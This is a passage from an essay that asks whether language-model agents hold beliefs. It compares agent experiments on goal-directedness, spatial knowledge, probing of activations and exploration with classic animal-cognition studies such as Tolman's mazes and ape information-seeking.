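The experimenter could devalue the report much more quickly by writing "We don't need the sales report any more." An agent of 2026 would very probably stop fetching it, but this would be weak evidence that the fetching had rested on a belief about its outcome. The sentence is close to an instruction, which an agent can follow without working out anything about commands and outcomes. A good predictor of text would also stop, because many stories and work emails include someone who stops asking for a report after hearing that it is no longer needed.

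Telling an agent something does not have to spoil the test. A woman who hears that her usual bakery has closed will walk to another one without first finding the door locked. Her walk is good evidence of belief because she was told about the bakery and worked out for herself what to do.

The test is therefore stronger when the agent must infer more to get from the message to the action. "Don't run the command kestrel" states the action. "The sales report is worthless" states the value of the outcome, so the agent must recall which command fetches the report. A message that the Lisbon office shut in March mentions neither the command nor the report. To use that message, the agent must have noticed that the sales report covers only Lisbon and that kestrel fetches it. If agents pass this version, with names and facts made up for the experiment, they are much less likely to be repeating a sequence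 of actions from their training text. They might still be reproducing a general pattern of human behaviour, that people don't bother to fetch useless things.

Replacing the message with experience helps less than it would with a rat, because the agent still learns that the figures are old by reading text, in this case the report. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence about whether language models have states that function like feeling good or bad, proposes a way to avoid this. The model moves through a maze one tile at a time, and researchers "steer" it by adding a signal to its internal activity that they think corresponds to something going well or badly. The signal is large and positive when the model moves onto a "gold" tile, large and negative for a "mold" tile, and small and negative for an ordinary path tile. Nothing in the text indicates how the model is doing. The researchers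 then turn the steering off and compare the model's choices with those of models that were never steered. Finally, they swap the signals for gold and mold and check whether the model's preference swaps too.

The reversal is the part closest to devaluation, but the model would get the new signal for choosing mold, so it could learn the new preference directly from the consequences of its moves. The rat has to change its behaviour before it has experienced the new consequence of pressing. To match that, the researchers would have to make the model dislike gold while it is outside the maze, then see where it goes when it returns. The proposal concerns feelings more than beliefs, and the review doesn't report that anyone has carried it out.

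### The nearest published experiments

No published study appears to have devalued an outcome for a language-model agent and then checked, with the results withheld, whether the agent stops taking the action that produced it. Several experiments nearly carry out one part of this test.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* changes how reliably an action produces its outcome. The agents have groups of tools whose reliability shifts during a session, and the researchers test whether the agents keep using tools that have stopped working well. They also resume and branch saved sessions, much as the kestrel experiment would. Switching tools would show that an agent can adjust to what its tools do, but it wouldn't rule out a habit, because the agent sees the old tool fail before it switches, and those failures would weaken a habit too. The study also doesn't vary whether the agent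 wants what the tool provides.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) varies the value of the outcome instead. The researchers gave seven models pairs of tasks that were identical except for what would supposedly happen if the work succeeded. For example, success might save some number of lives in one country or another, or bring about one policy or another. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Judges who didn't know the stakes then compared each pair to see whether a model had done better work for the outcome it valued more. In the subtitle, the researchers call the result a "utility-behavior gap".

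This seems to be evidence against the idea that the models' preferences are desires, because a desire should affect what its holder does. But the models may have done their best for both outcomes, as a conscientious doctor would for two patients, in which case their preferences wouldn't affect the quality of their work. Or they may not have believed that an essay would save anyone. A better test would let the model choose which of two jobs to do.

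The most detailed of these studies is about how fully models pursue a goal that someone has given them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Success alone doesn't measure this, since a model can fail through lack of ability. So they compare the model's average result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

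GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than acting at random would.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair makes a 15 cm tower on average. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. If a model could build a 17 cm tower by making full use of its measuring skill, but builds one of 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. To estimate how well a model could do, the researchers tested each ability separately, for instance by asking for the height of a single block, and then used the results to simulate the whole task. In other tasks, the model had to arrange blocks into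 two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with 20% of its actions replaced by random ones and with Wikipedia passages added as distractions.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and newer models have since replaced both. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when it had to go on to build something than when it only had to find the height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm for three of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

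The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model rather than an effect of one prompt. Everitt and colleagues also found that the length of the text didn't explain the decline in measuring. They acknowledge that training may have given the models competing goals, such as finishing quickly.

A high score doesn't distinguish a goal-directed action from a habit, which makes it hard to use as evidence of belief. One of the additional tests knocks down a tower of up to 15 blocks and gives the model credit for rebuilding it. An overtrained rat acting from habit would also do well on a test like that. Everitt and colleagues notice a version of this problem in their own data. They also used the number of measurements as a sign of persistence, and it largely matched the models' goal-directedness scores. But the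 weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, so the researchers compared medians, which a few stuck runs hardly affect. They mention devaluation among the tests that psychologists use on people, but didn't try it on the models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a later study, varies the layout and goals of a grid world but doesn't devalue an outcome.

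The closest they came to testing devaluation was changing the system prompt, the standing instructions, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the tower task. The model did worse, especially with five blocks, when the prompt included the sentence "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". It did better when told to "really go for it", though still well short of what its abilities allowed. So its effort varies with what it reads about the value of the result. But the discouraging sentence practically invites laziness and would fit any task. A better test would give the model two towers to build and tell it, partway through, that nobody will use one of them. If it kept measuring blocks carefully for the tower someone needed but stopped measuring them for the other, laziness wouldn't explain the difference.

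## What agents know about the environments they act in

In an experiment by the psychologists Tolman and Honzik, three groups of hungry rats ran the same maze day after day. The first group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found any and hardly improved. The third found none for ten days, and on the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end. According to *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, these rats caught up with the first group and even ran faster.

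The rats had evidently learned the maze during the ten days without food, although their running hadn't shown it. Psychologists call this latent learning. The experiment is roughly the reverse of a devaluation test, because it gave the rats a reason to act instead of taking one away.

Latent learning is better evidence of belief than success on a trained route. A rat that has often run to food by the same route may be making each turn out of habit, but food can't have strengthened the correct turns in rats that hadn't yet found food in the maze. (Getting out of the maze was a small reward, but it barely improved the performance of the rats that never found food.) The latent learners also used what they had learned for a purpose they didn't have when they learned it, as we would expect if their representation of the maze was decoupled.

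Another test of what an agent knows about its environment is whether it can find a new route. A man who has memorised the walk from the station to his office can get there every morning without knowing where either building is. If workmen close the road, he can't find another way, but someone who knows where the buildings are can.

### The sunburst maze

Tolman believed that rats learn something like a map. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats to cross a platform and follow a winding runway to food. They then blocked the runway and added 18 paths that fanned out from the platform, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, report that 19 of 53 rats (36%) chose that path. Only 12 of the paths counted in the results, so about 8% of the rats would have chosen it by chance.

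Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat this. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and people from 13 published studies, including the original. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. They favoured paths next to the old route in 32% and had no preference in 26%. Tolman's rats may have headed for a lamp behind the food. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version with no such landmark near the goal, and they didn't choose the most direct corridor.

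*Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* argues that no animal has been conclusively shown to have a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, a memory of landmarks that lets it take new shortcuts, because there has always been a simpler explanation for the shortcuts. The article adds that some researchers use "cognitive map" for any representation of space, which is much easier to establish. Tolman's own meaning is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman through later psychology, as an early believer in mental representations, badly distorts what he wrote.

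The people in Wilson and Wilson's experiment surely had beliefs about the corridors they had just walked through. Failing to find a shortcut therefore doesn't show that a creature has no beliefs about its surroundings. It may know a lot about particular places without having put them together into an accurate layout.

The evidence for that more modest kind of knowledge is better. Gilroy and Pearce (2014), in *The Role of Local, Distal, and Global Information in Latent Spatial Learning*, repeatedly placed rats on an underwater platform in one corner of a square pool. When they later removed the platform and released the rats into the water, the rats spent most of their time in that corner. The rats couldn't have learned a sequence of movements that led there, because the experimenters had always put them on the platform by hand. They identified the corner by the brightness of the walls, and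 there was no evidence that they had learned how it related to the shape of the whole pool.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that latent learning occurs in mazes of various structures, but that how rats first explore a maze strongly affects how they later learn to find a reward in it.

### A quiz after the work

A rat can't describe a maze, so psychologists have to change the maze or the reward to find out what the rat knows. Experimenters can ask a language-model agent directly. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Task-to-Quiz, in which they gave agents tasks in text-based games and then quizzed them about the places where the agents had just worked.

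Liu and colleagues built 30 games, each with rooms, objects, doors, containers and keys. The easiest games have three to five rooms and the hardest have 16 to 20. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and outputs one command at a time. A typical task is to fetch a key from the floor of the canteen. They chose 224 tasks that together would take an agent to as many rooms and objects as possible.

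The quizzes contain 1,967 questions about where things are, which rooms connect, which direction one room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and whether things are locked or open. A program marks the answers using the game's records. If the agent never had the chance to learn something, for instance because it never entered the kitchen where the apple was, the correct answer is "non-answerable".

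These are the results for four models that had the full record of their play in the context window:

| Model | Tasks completed | Whole quiz | Where things are | Which rooms connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 68.4% | 59.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 69.9% |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but scored lowest on the quiz. The highest quiz score came from Qwen3-32B, which completed the fewest tasks. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy games and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz scores changed much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that task completion is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment. They think agents know so little mainly because they explore too little.

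The quiz gives agents a point for declining to answer when they haven't seen the evidence, which makes the comparison between models hard to interpret. Suppose one agent has seen the evidence for 80 of 100 answers and remembers half of them. It gets 40 points for what it remembers and can get 20 for declining the other questions, for a score of 60. Another agent has seen the evidence for only 20 answers and also remembers half. It gets 10 points for what it remembers and 80 for declining, so it scores 90, although it knows a quarter as much about the game.

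Something like this may explain Qwen3-32B's result, since an agent that fails most of its tasks probably reaches fewer rooms. Liu and colleagues found that models often got credit for answering "non-answerable" to questions about directions and connections, and Qwen3-32B had its biggest leads over GPT-5.1 on these questions, 13 and 18 points. On questions about where things are, which models more often answered from what they had seen, it led by less than one point. Qwen3-32B with an add-on memory system had the highest quiz score, 60.3%, but completed only 18.3% of its tasks. A fairer comparison would use only questions whose answers both agents had a chance to learn.

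Liu and colleagues tried three memory systems with the three models other than GPT-5.1. Task success fell in every case, while quiz scores rose slightly in two cases and fell in the rest. They suggest that the summaries these systems store leave out small details that the full record keeps. If so, an agent can lose information about its environment because a program left it out of a summary, just as Smallville's characters did when the program failed to retrieve a memory.

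### Success that an agent can't explain

GPT-5.1 still completed more than two-thirds of its tasks while getting half the quiz wrong. This doesn't show that it was acting without beliefs.

The agent may not have needed the facts it got wrong. Someone can fetch a key from a canteen without noticing which way the corridor runs. The agent may also have relied on very short-lived information, reading each room's description and choosing a sensible exit. In that case it had at most beliefs about the room it was in, and no map of the building.

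An agent that can't answer questions about its environment may still have information that it uses to get around. Many fast typists have to stop and think when someone asks which letter is to the right of V, although they can type it at once. By Sterelny's standard, the typist's information is less like a belief because it is useful for typing and little else. But failing to answer questions doesn't rule out belief, since rats can't answer them either.

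Some questions also require more than knowing a route. To say which direction the pantry lies from the bedroom, an agent may have to combine several moves recorded far apart in its context window. The questions are about the start of the game, so to answer correctly, an agent that has opened a locked chest presumably has to remember that it was locked.

An experiment modelled on Tolman and Honzik's would help separate these explanations. Suppose an agent passes through the pantry on an errand, and the description of the room mentions apples. Later, the experimenter asks it to fetch an apple and compares its route with that of a copy that has never been in the house. If the first agent goes straight to the pantry and the copy has to search, the first has used information for a new purpose that it had no reason to note at the time. Liu and colleagues come close to this, because an agent in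 one of their hard games has about 12 tasks to do in the same rooms. But they report how many tasks the agents completed, not whether the agents took more direct routes in the later ones.

### Looking for a map inside the model

Researchers can also look for a map in the model's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model moves one step at a time towards a goal in a square grid 7 to 15 cells wide. At every step, the prompt shows the whole grid, including the walls, so the model doesn't have to explore or remember anything.

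The researchers first checked whether the model relied on accidental features of the layout, such as a tendency for the goal to be on the right. They mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. These changes made no significant difference to the model's performance across 300 pairs of grids, but larger grids and denser walls made it less accurate. So the model uses what the grid shows in many arrangements, which is some evidence of belief, though an ordinary route-finding program would do the same.

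The researchers also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An indifferent model would have done so in about half.

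The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must collect one before it can open a door. Collecting a key adds no moves when the route past it is equally short, so a cautious person might do it as well. The extra moves in the grids without a door are harder to justify, because the model's input showed that there was nothing to unlock.

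The researchers looked for a map by training probes to predict the contents of each grid cell from the activations. The better kind of probe was correct about 70% of the time. It rarely missed the goal or the agent, but it tended to mark neighbouring cells as well, and it was imprecise about the walls. This map is much rougher than the one researchers recovered from Othello-GPT. When the probe was limited to one cell for the goal and one for the agent, it was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

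After the model had written out its reasoning, the map became harder to read, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The next move became easier to read, and a decoder's accuracy in predicting it rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the surroundings to choosing a step. The model hasn't necessarily lost the map, because the grid is still in its context window and the model can process it again.

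A map decoded from a model is evidence of belief only if it also guides what the model does. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones according to the decoded map, but about 87% were the best according to the real grid, so the decoded map predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well. The researchers attribute this to the probe, which reduces an imprecise position to a single cell. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded map fit the moves better than the real grid did. But the fit would probably have improved even if their explanation were wrong, since allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct.

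The model's mistakes look like more promising evidence. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, as we would expect if the model had the goal's location slightly wrong. But in an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move can easily be right on a slightly inaccurate map by chance. The figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for random wrong moves.

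A more direct test is to change the map and see whether the model's move changes. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once always did. A control substitution that should have made no difference made none in 144 attempts. The information therefore affects what the model does, but it seems to be spread across many layers. The experiment doesn't show that the map the probes read from one layer guides any moves.

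The researchers also tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent came near them, which is closer to a rat's situation. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Its written reasoning was mostly about its current position and included little about earlier moves. Every uncovered cell stayed visible, so neither model needed to remember the layout. The researchers didn't develop these informal trials into a full experiment, but the results suggest that an agent can have an accurate map and still use it badly.

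### Rodent experiments as text

An agent may also perform poorly because of the setup. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard rodent experiments into grids of text characters and tested 13 language models on them. Every experiment uses the same prompt, which tells the model to maximise reward but not what produces it. The model receives its last five observations and actions, and can keep up to 500 characters of notes.

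Among models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, succeeding in 68.0% of trials, compared with 38.0% for random moves and roughly 78.9% for rodents. Bugaud also tested stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7% and three others also exceeded the rodent figure, but GPT-4.1 scored 55.6%.

The comparison with rodents is very loose. No rodent did these tasks, and Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves of animals that had trained over several sessions. The models' scores are also inflated, because each counts only the best of three ways of displaying each task. Using only the view from above lowers them by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%. Some tasks also don't test what they test in animals. In the Morris water maze, a rat has to remember where a platform is hidden under the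 water, but in the text version a symbol marks the platform, and a simple program that looks for the symbol succeeds every time.

Some of the tasks can't distinguish knowledge from habit. A small reinforcement-learning program with no language model in it scored 98% at pressing the right lever and 100% at crossing a box to avoid a penalty, but 0% in all the spatial mazes. The radial arm maze is more revealing because the agent has to keep track of something that changes as it acts. Four of the maze's eight arms contain food, and the agent has to collect it all without going back to an arm it has emptied. The best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with about 70% for rodents, 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.7.

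The stronger models had the same prompt and the same space for notes, so the interface doesn't make the radial maze impossible. It may still be a bigger handicap for a weaker model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored from 20% to 57% across the nine tasks when Bugaud changed settings such as how many past steps it received and how many moves it had to choose at once. Some of that range is chance, though he attributes all of it to the interface. Each score comes from only 15 trials per task, and runs with identical default settings gave 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effect of history, since the model scored 57.0% with one past step and 26.7% with ten. An observer who had seen only the ten-step result might have concluded that the model couldn't learn these tasks at all.

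Researchers who study animals face the same problem. Most attempts to repeat the sunburst experiment with rats used albino strains, which generally see less well than the pigmented rats Tolman probably had. Duvelle and Grieves point out that poor eyesight might have kept the albino rats from using distant landmarks. But pigmented rats mostly failed to take the shortcut too, so eyesight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Researchers can rule out a bad interface as the cause of an agent's failure in the same way, by changing the display, the notes and the length of the history and checking whether the agent still fails.

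In Bugaud's study, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95% on the task where the agent has to cross a box to avoid a penalty, while most of the stronger models scored between 10% and 40%. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models are more cautious about acting on unreliable feedback and run out of time, because each trial lasts only 50 steps. Trials of 200 steps would test this. If the stronger models did well, the time limit would explain their low scores. If they still stayed where they were, they would probably not have learned what the warning signal meant, or not have used what they had learned.

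## Exploring and gathering information before acting

Liu and colleagues think the agents in their text-based games knew so little about the rooms mainly because they explored too little. Exploring can also be evidence of belief. A woman who stops to read the timetable before walking to a platform gains only information by stopping. That is useful if she is unsure which platform her train leaves from, but wastes time if she is sure. So an observer who knows she wants to catch the train can learn something about her beliefs from whether she stops.

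The psychologists Call and Carpenter offered chimpanzees and orangutans a choice between opaque tubes, one of which contained food. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, apes that had watched the experimenter hide the food chose a tube more or less immediately. Apes that hadn't seen where it was hidden bent down to look into the tubes before choosing.

The apes may have followed a simple rule without reflecting on their own ignorance: go to food they had seen, and otherwise search. A rule about food alone probably doesn't fully explain their searching, because Bohn, Allritz and colleagues (2017), in *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes*, found that apes also looked more when they needed to know a tool's length and had no earlier information about it. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* describes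 a stricter test, which is whether an animal searches for the particular fact it lacks. An animal that does so may represent *what* it doesn't know, while one that simply searches may only be uncertain.

Belief probably requires only the simpler ability. An ape that looks only when it needs to must have some state that leaves open which tube the food is in, and that state changes what the ape does.

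### What checking is worth

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by choosing after learning something than by choosing before. Suppose a $10 prize is behind one of two doors, with a 0.6 probability that it is behind door A, and an agent may open only one door. Without more information, the agent should open A, for an expected 0.6 × $10 = $6. If it can pay $1 to check behind A first, it will always find the prize and end up with $10 − $1 = $9. The information is worth $10 − $6 = $4, which is more than the $1 it costs.

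If the probability is 0.99, guessing yields 9.9 and checking still yields 9, so the agent should just open door A. In general, where V is the value of the prize, c the cost of checking and p the probability of the likelier door, checking pays when

1 − p > c / V

If the prize is 10 and checking costs 1, an agent that represents its uncertainty and wants the prize should check when it is less than 90% sure which door to open. It should therefore check at 60% but not at 99%. If the prize shrinks to 2, it should no longer check at 60%, because guessing then yields 1.2 on average and checking yields 1. It should never pay to learn the colour of the wallpaper behind the doors, since that wouldn't change which door it opens.

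One check is weak evidence of any of this, because an agent that always checks will get the first case right. An experimenter has to vary the probability, the effort of checking and the reward, and see whether the agent's checking changes in response. Researchers have begun to do this with animals. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) studied how effort and stakes affect whether monkeys look into tubes.

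### Models that can look before they answer

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a language model a problem much like the one with the doors. A prize is in one of three boxes. The model can choose a box immediately or look inside boxes first, but each look multiplies its winnings by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, a prize of 1 is worth 0.8 after one look and 0.64 after two.

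Across 100 games, Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the strategy the researchers treat as optimal 23% of the time when the prompt left out the probabilities and 94% of the time when the prompt included them. When it had the probabilities but couldn't reason in writing, it did so 20% of the time.

The 94% shows that the model can work out when to check, but the prompt states the uncertainty as a number, so the game is close to a textbook exercise, much like Cappelen and Dever's marbles. The 23% isn't evidence that the model handles uncertainty badly, because nobody can play this game well without the probabilities.

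Another of Ding and colleagues' tasks depends on an uncertainty that the prompt doesn't state. The model gets a factual question, which it can answer from memory or after retrieving some text, but retrieval multiplies the reward by a discount factor. Always retrieving raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8%. With a discount factor of 0.5, an answer after retrieval is worth about 0.5 × 0.578 = 0.29 on average, so the model should retrieve only when its chance of being right from memory is below about 29%.

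Without written reasoning, the model retrieved for 97.7% of questions, regardless of the cost. With reasoning, it retrieved for 61.4%. It tended to answer if it came up with a plausible answer and to retrieve otherwise. It adjusted only weakly to the cost, but did much better once the researchers added an estimate of its chance of being right to the prompt. So whether the model retrieved depended partly on what it could recall, as it would in an agent that represents its uncertainty. But its weak response to cost counts against the idea that it was weighing that uncertainty against the cost of retrieving.

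### Settling on a partner too soon

Checking a door settles the question at once, but many questions take repeated trials. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two partners for 50 rounds. The model wasn't told that one partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Each round, the prompt listed how often the model had chosen each partner and how well each had done. They ran the experiment 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

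All three models tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it. In many runs they chose the better partner in nearly all 50 rounds, and in many others they hardly chose it at all. A model that spends all 50 rounds with the worse partner gets only five fewer right answers on average, but it never learns that the other partner is better.

For comparison, the researchers ran a simple algorithm that adds a bonus to each partner's success rate. In a standard version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that partner. Suppose that after ten rounds partner A has succeeded in six of nine tries and partner B has failed in its only one. A's score is 0.67 + 0.72 = 1.39 and B's is 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the algorithm tries B again, treating one failure as very little information. In most runs,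 it ended up choosing the better partner much more often than the worse one.

A model could end up with the worse partner without making a mistake, since even someone who tried each partner 25 times would see the worse one ahead about one time in five. It is more telling that the models so often stopped trying the other partner after a few rounds, as if a short record were enough to show who was better. They may also have treated each round as a separate question about who looks better now, which would give them no reason to explore. But telling agents to explore doesn't seem to solve the problem. In larger experiments, Choi and colleagues told agents to balance exploring with using what they had learned, and the agents often did worse than if they had picked partners at random.

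Researchers call tasks like this bandit problems, after slot machines. In 2024 they tested the models of the time on many of them and found failures in models such as GPT-4. GPT-5, released a year later, still committed to one option too early.

### A hundred steps with no task

Tolman and Honzik's rats learned a maze before there was any food in it. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran a similar experiment with agents. They placed each agent in a simulated house, a science laboratory or a crafting game, gave it up to 100 steps, and told it only to explore and gather useful information. They had listed in advance the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover, and measured the share that each agent found.

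The agent's findings then went into the prompt of a second agent, always Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same environment. The last column shows the change in the second agent's success rate compared with starting the tasks directly.

| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in later success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
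| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The weaker models' exploration made the later agent slightly worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shallow or repetitive searches, which fill the prompt with incomplete and distracting notes. But these small losses don't closely follow the share each model discovered, since Qwen2.5-7B discovered the least and its exploration reduced the later agent's performance the least.

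Claude Opus 4.5's result is the most interesting for the question of belief because the information it collected before anyone had set a task later helped with tasks it had never seen. We would expect this of a decoupled representation, although a different model did the tasks, working from a written summary. Some of the 8.6 points may also reflect how well Claude summarises rather than how well it explores. An experimenter could separate the two by having Claude summarise the weaker models' explorations.

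### Intending to explore

An agent may also explore badly even when its reasoning contains many plans to explore. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments. In one of the seven datasets, a reaction has 1,728 possible recipes, each with a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. The model picks five recipes, sees how well they worked, and repeats this until it has tried 50. The results come from a table of real experiments.

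With so few trials, it helps to try recipes unlike those already tested. The models mentioned exploration in their reasoning in 92% of cases, but they mostly chose recipes close to ones already in the prompt. For example, a model might keep the same ligand and solvent and change only the temperature. Only one of the statistical methods used for comparison stayed closer to its earlier choices, and it works by changing a single ingredient of the best recipe so far. Having the models write out their reasoning made them stay even closer to earlier recipes.

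Another language model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. The ratings did not correlate with how unusual or how new the chosen recipes were, and had only a weak positive correlation with how many new options they covered.

Akke and colleagues think that the models sincerely intend to explore and act on the intention, but can't identify the recipes they know least about, which the researchers call a competence gap. They reject the more obvious explanation that the models write about exploring only because people do so when they plan experiments, and that this talk has nothing to do with the models' choices. In support, they report that telling the models explicitly to explore made no difference, while giving them a statistical tool that estimates uncertainty helped. When the researchers also removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that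 the model could learn from the data only through the tool, its choices became about as exploratory as those of a standard statistical method and matched its stated intentions more closely.

This is some evidence that the stated intentions matter, but the tool makes them much easier to carry out. A model that intends to explore can set the tool to favour uncertain recipes, and the tool finds them. Without the tool, the model has to work out which of 1,728 recipes are most uncertain given the past results. The improvement may therefore be better evidence that the model can choose the right setting than that it represents its own uncertainty.

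If Akke and colleagues are right, the models are a little like a tourist who wants to see an unfamiliar part of a city but keeps walking around the streets near her hotel. She believes there is more to see but has a poor idea of where it is. In the terms of the capuchin study, she knows that she is ignorant of the city, but not what she is ignorant of. An agent can therefore explore badly and still have beliefs, including the belief that it should explore.

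The researchers also tracked the models' beliefs about which ingredients were best, as expressed in their reasoning. These beliefs shifted too much in response to new results, especially after the first batch. So ignoring the data doesn't explain why the models stayed close to earlier recipes.

### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions

An agent can fail at a task like this because it collects the wrong evidence or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence it has. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, designed a game to tell these two causes apart. Each of four buttons shows a red or green light when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets 2 to 15 presses, without knowing the number in advance, and then has to say which button is the odd one. In each round, up to three buttons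 may be out of use.

Suppose that one of four buttons is odd. It shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show red or green equally often. A player presses only button A and sees red twice. This is (0.9 / 0.5)² = 3.24 times as likely if A is the odd button as if it isn't, so the probability that A is odd rises from 25% to 3.24 / (3.24 + 3) = 52%. If the next press shows green, which is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely from the odd button, the probability falls to 18%. A player who still picks A has drawn a bad conclusion from her evidence, while one who spends every press on A and then picks sensibly from what she has seen has collected evidence badly.

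The researchers measured how much players lost through bad conclusions and through bad evidence by keeping the evidence each player had collected and replacing her final answer with the best one for that evidence. Suppose a player wins 50% of her games but would have won 58% with the best answers, and a near-optimal player wins 70%. She has lost 8 percentage points through bad conclusions and 12 through bad evidence.

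Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the models played more than 55,000 games in all. People won about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people overall, and the top quarter of people did roughly 7 percentage points better.

Written reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions, and the best reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people did, or better. Reasoning improved the models' choice of evidence only modestly. The best models chose evidence almost as well as the lower three-quarters of the people, but the top quarter chose much better than any model. Models that used little or no reasoning hardly improved in longer games, although more presses gave them more evidence.

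This suggests that a model can have a fairly accurate estimate of how likely each button is and still not use it well to choose what to press next. In a creature with beliefs, we would expect the same estimate to guide both the final answer and the next press. But the less skilled people had this gap too. Choosing what to press next is also harder than giving the final answer, because the player has to consider results that haven't happened yet. The researchers could calculate the best final answer directly but had to train a separate program to find a good way of pressing the buttons.

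### Why agents might explore too little

As in the umbrella problem, an agent that doesn't check may have no representation of its uncertainty, or it may have one and not value the result enough to check. If checking behind door A reduces the reward by 5 instead of 1, guessing yields 6 on average and checking yields 5, so an agent with an accurate estimate of 0.6 should guess. Training could have a similar effect. If developers reward short solutions, an agent may learn to treat every extra step as a large penalty.

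Training on tasks appears to narrow exploration. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to complete tasks, then let it explore freely. In the science laboratory, it stopped after an average of 7.4 steps, compared with 63.4 before the training, and discovered 15.4% of what there was to find, down from 32.1%. Across the three environments, the same training cut the share Qwen3-4B discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%.

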